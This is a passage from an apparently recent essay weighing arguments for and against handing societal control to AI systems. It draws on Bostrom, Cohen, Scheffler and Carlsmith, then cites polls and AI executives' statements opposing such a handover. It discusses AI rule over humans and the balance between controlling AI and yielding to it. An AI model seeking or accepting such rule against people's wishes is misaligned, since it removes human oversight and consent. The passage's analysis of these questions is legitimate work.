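If several AI systems with unrelated training and different starting values all reached the same moral conclusion, a shared insight might explain it better than coincidence. Present systems aren't independent in this way. Their developers train them on much of the same human writing, so their agreement may only repeat what people have written. One AI company researcher at the New York symposium took comfort in the AIs' training on human writing, telling Samuel that the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

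Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI might work out exactly what was good and have no motivation to pursue it, just as a historian of religion can explain a creed perfectly without following it. The realist who favours a handover therefore has to show both that the AI would know the correct values and that it would act on them.

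### Reasons to keep what we already value

Some philosophers, including G.A. Cohen in *Rescuing Conservatism*, think that people who value a particular thing have a reason to preserve it even if something better could replace it. A college might decline to turn itself into a slightly better institution because its members value the one they have. Cohen, a socialist, didn't want to conserve injustice, which he thought had no value worth keeping. He also allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to preserve something valuable.

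On this view, comparing humanity to a torch that carries a flame is incomplete, because it implies that humanity is a container for consciousness that we should exchange as soon as a better one comes along. Parents don't think of their children that way, and would be appalled by an offer to replace them with happier ones.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is normally, in part, to want it to last. In his earlier book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that humanity has become infertile, but everyone now alive will live out a normal life. Scheffler expects that many people would then lose much of their interest in projects such as the search for a cure for cancer, because the point of those projects depends on people who will live after them.

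Successionists could reply that AI successors would carry on our projects. They might continue our mathematics, and perhaps our music, but a cure for cancer would be useless in a world without bodies. Scheffler's argument therefore counts heavily against replacement and less clearly against a handover that humans survive. Cohen's reason may matter more against such a handover, because self-government is one of the valuable things people would lose.

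Comparing approvals could not settle the choice, because each option would produce people who approved of it. The conservative answer offers a way to choose, since only one set of valuable things already exists. Those deciding now can give weight to those things without claiming that their own values are better than everyone else's. But if AI rule turned out to be valuable after a handover, people who grew up under it would have the same kind of reason to preserve it.

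It is harder to say how much weight the conservative reason deserves. Cohen's view supports declining AI government if it would make life only slightly better, but doesn't explain how to weigh conservation against benefits as large as ending war and most disease. It also provides no way to identify what is worth conserving. Slaveholders thought their society was valuable, and Cohen's exclusion of injustice helps only those who can already recognise injustice, so the question of who is right remains.

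### Between control and surrender

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a position between controlling AI completely and giving way to it. The series begins with a warning that being gentle and respectful toward another kind of creature doesn't make it safe. Carlsmith's example is Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and treated them with great affection until one killed him.

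Carlsmith is equally wary of the attitude he calls "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence on its own. A deep atheist doesn't expect either to produce good results unless someone with good values is steering. This is a strong motive for keeping AI under control, but Carlsmith notes that the same mistrust can spread to other people. If a powerful mind would ruin the future by pursuing slightly different values to the limit, then a neighbour's values are dangerous too. A deep atheist would then have a reason to take control from her neighbours before they do the same to her.

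He finds a partial alternative in the liberal habits that already help people with very different values live together, such as tolerance, cooperation and respect for one another's boundaries. People can treat an AI system decently without sharing its values, thinking them as good as their own, or letting it override everyone else.

He also discusses C.S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which warned that a generation able to condition its descendants' values would rule them like a tyrant. Carlsmith accepts that we will influence those who come after us, and asks how to do it without tyranny. His question suggests a limit on training. Developers can't avoid giving an AI system some values, but they could choose not to train it to approve of its own rule, just as a decent parent passes on values without teaching a child that the parent is always right.

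This middle position would favour sharing power and avoiding any step that made one side's values permanent. Its weakness is that liberal tolerance has usually depended on a rough balance of power, or on a state able to restrain the strong. If AI systems became far more capable than every human institution, people could respect the systems' boundaries but might be unable to defend their own. Carlsmith's approach describes how the two sides should behave, but it explains less well what would make the stronger side comply.

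### What people say now

People living before a handover can at least say what they think of the idea. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults.

| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
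| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

Teslo stresses that the survey asked about futures that AI companies present as successes, so respondents weren't just afraid that the technology would fail.

Other polls support a narrower conclusion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national surveys in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Someone could agree with that and still welcome AI government in fifty years. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters in another study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. All of these polls cover only the United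 States.

Such answers are weak evidence of how good life under AI would be, because the respondents know no more about it than anyone else. They are better evidence of whether people consent. A patient who refuses an operation she barely understands has still refused it, and a government that handed over power against the wishes of most voters couldn't excuse itself by pointing to their ignorance.

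Opinion within the AI world seems more divided. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is one observer's impression and not a survey result. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of AI rule a "silent consensus" in his published lecture *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." People who accept a handover because they think it is inevitable resemble Ullmann-Margalit's converts, and they haven't judged it to be good.

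Official statements overwhelmingly reject a deliberate handover. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Mills quotes Meta's Alexandr Wang as saying that we "should not be okay" with handing society over to AI. According to Castro, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

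The companies' statements are weaker evidence than the polls because the companies have products to sell. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of surrendering decisions to AI will feed a public backlash. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human control without substantially changing what they build. Williams doubts Amodei's own denial and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

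Even a sincere refusal may not be enough to prevent a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI leaders know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would not last long, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Many Americans may be willing to go that far. In the Blue Rose survey, the share who would stop AI from advancing was almost as large as the share who rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. But the two groups could overlap by as little as 17 per cent of respondents, so the totals don't show how many of those who reject AI rule would also stop AI from advancing.
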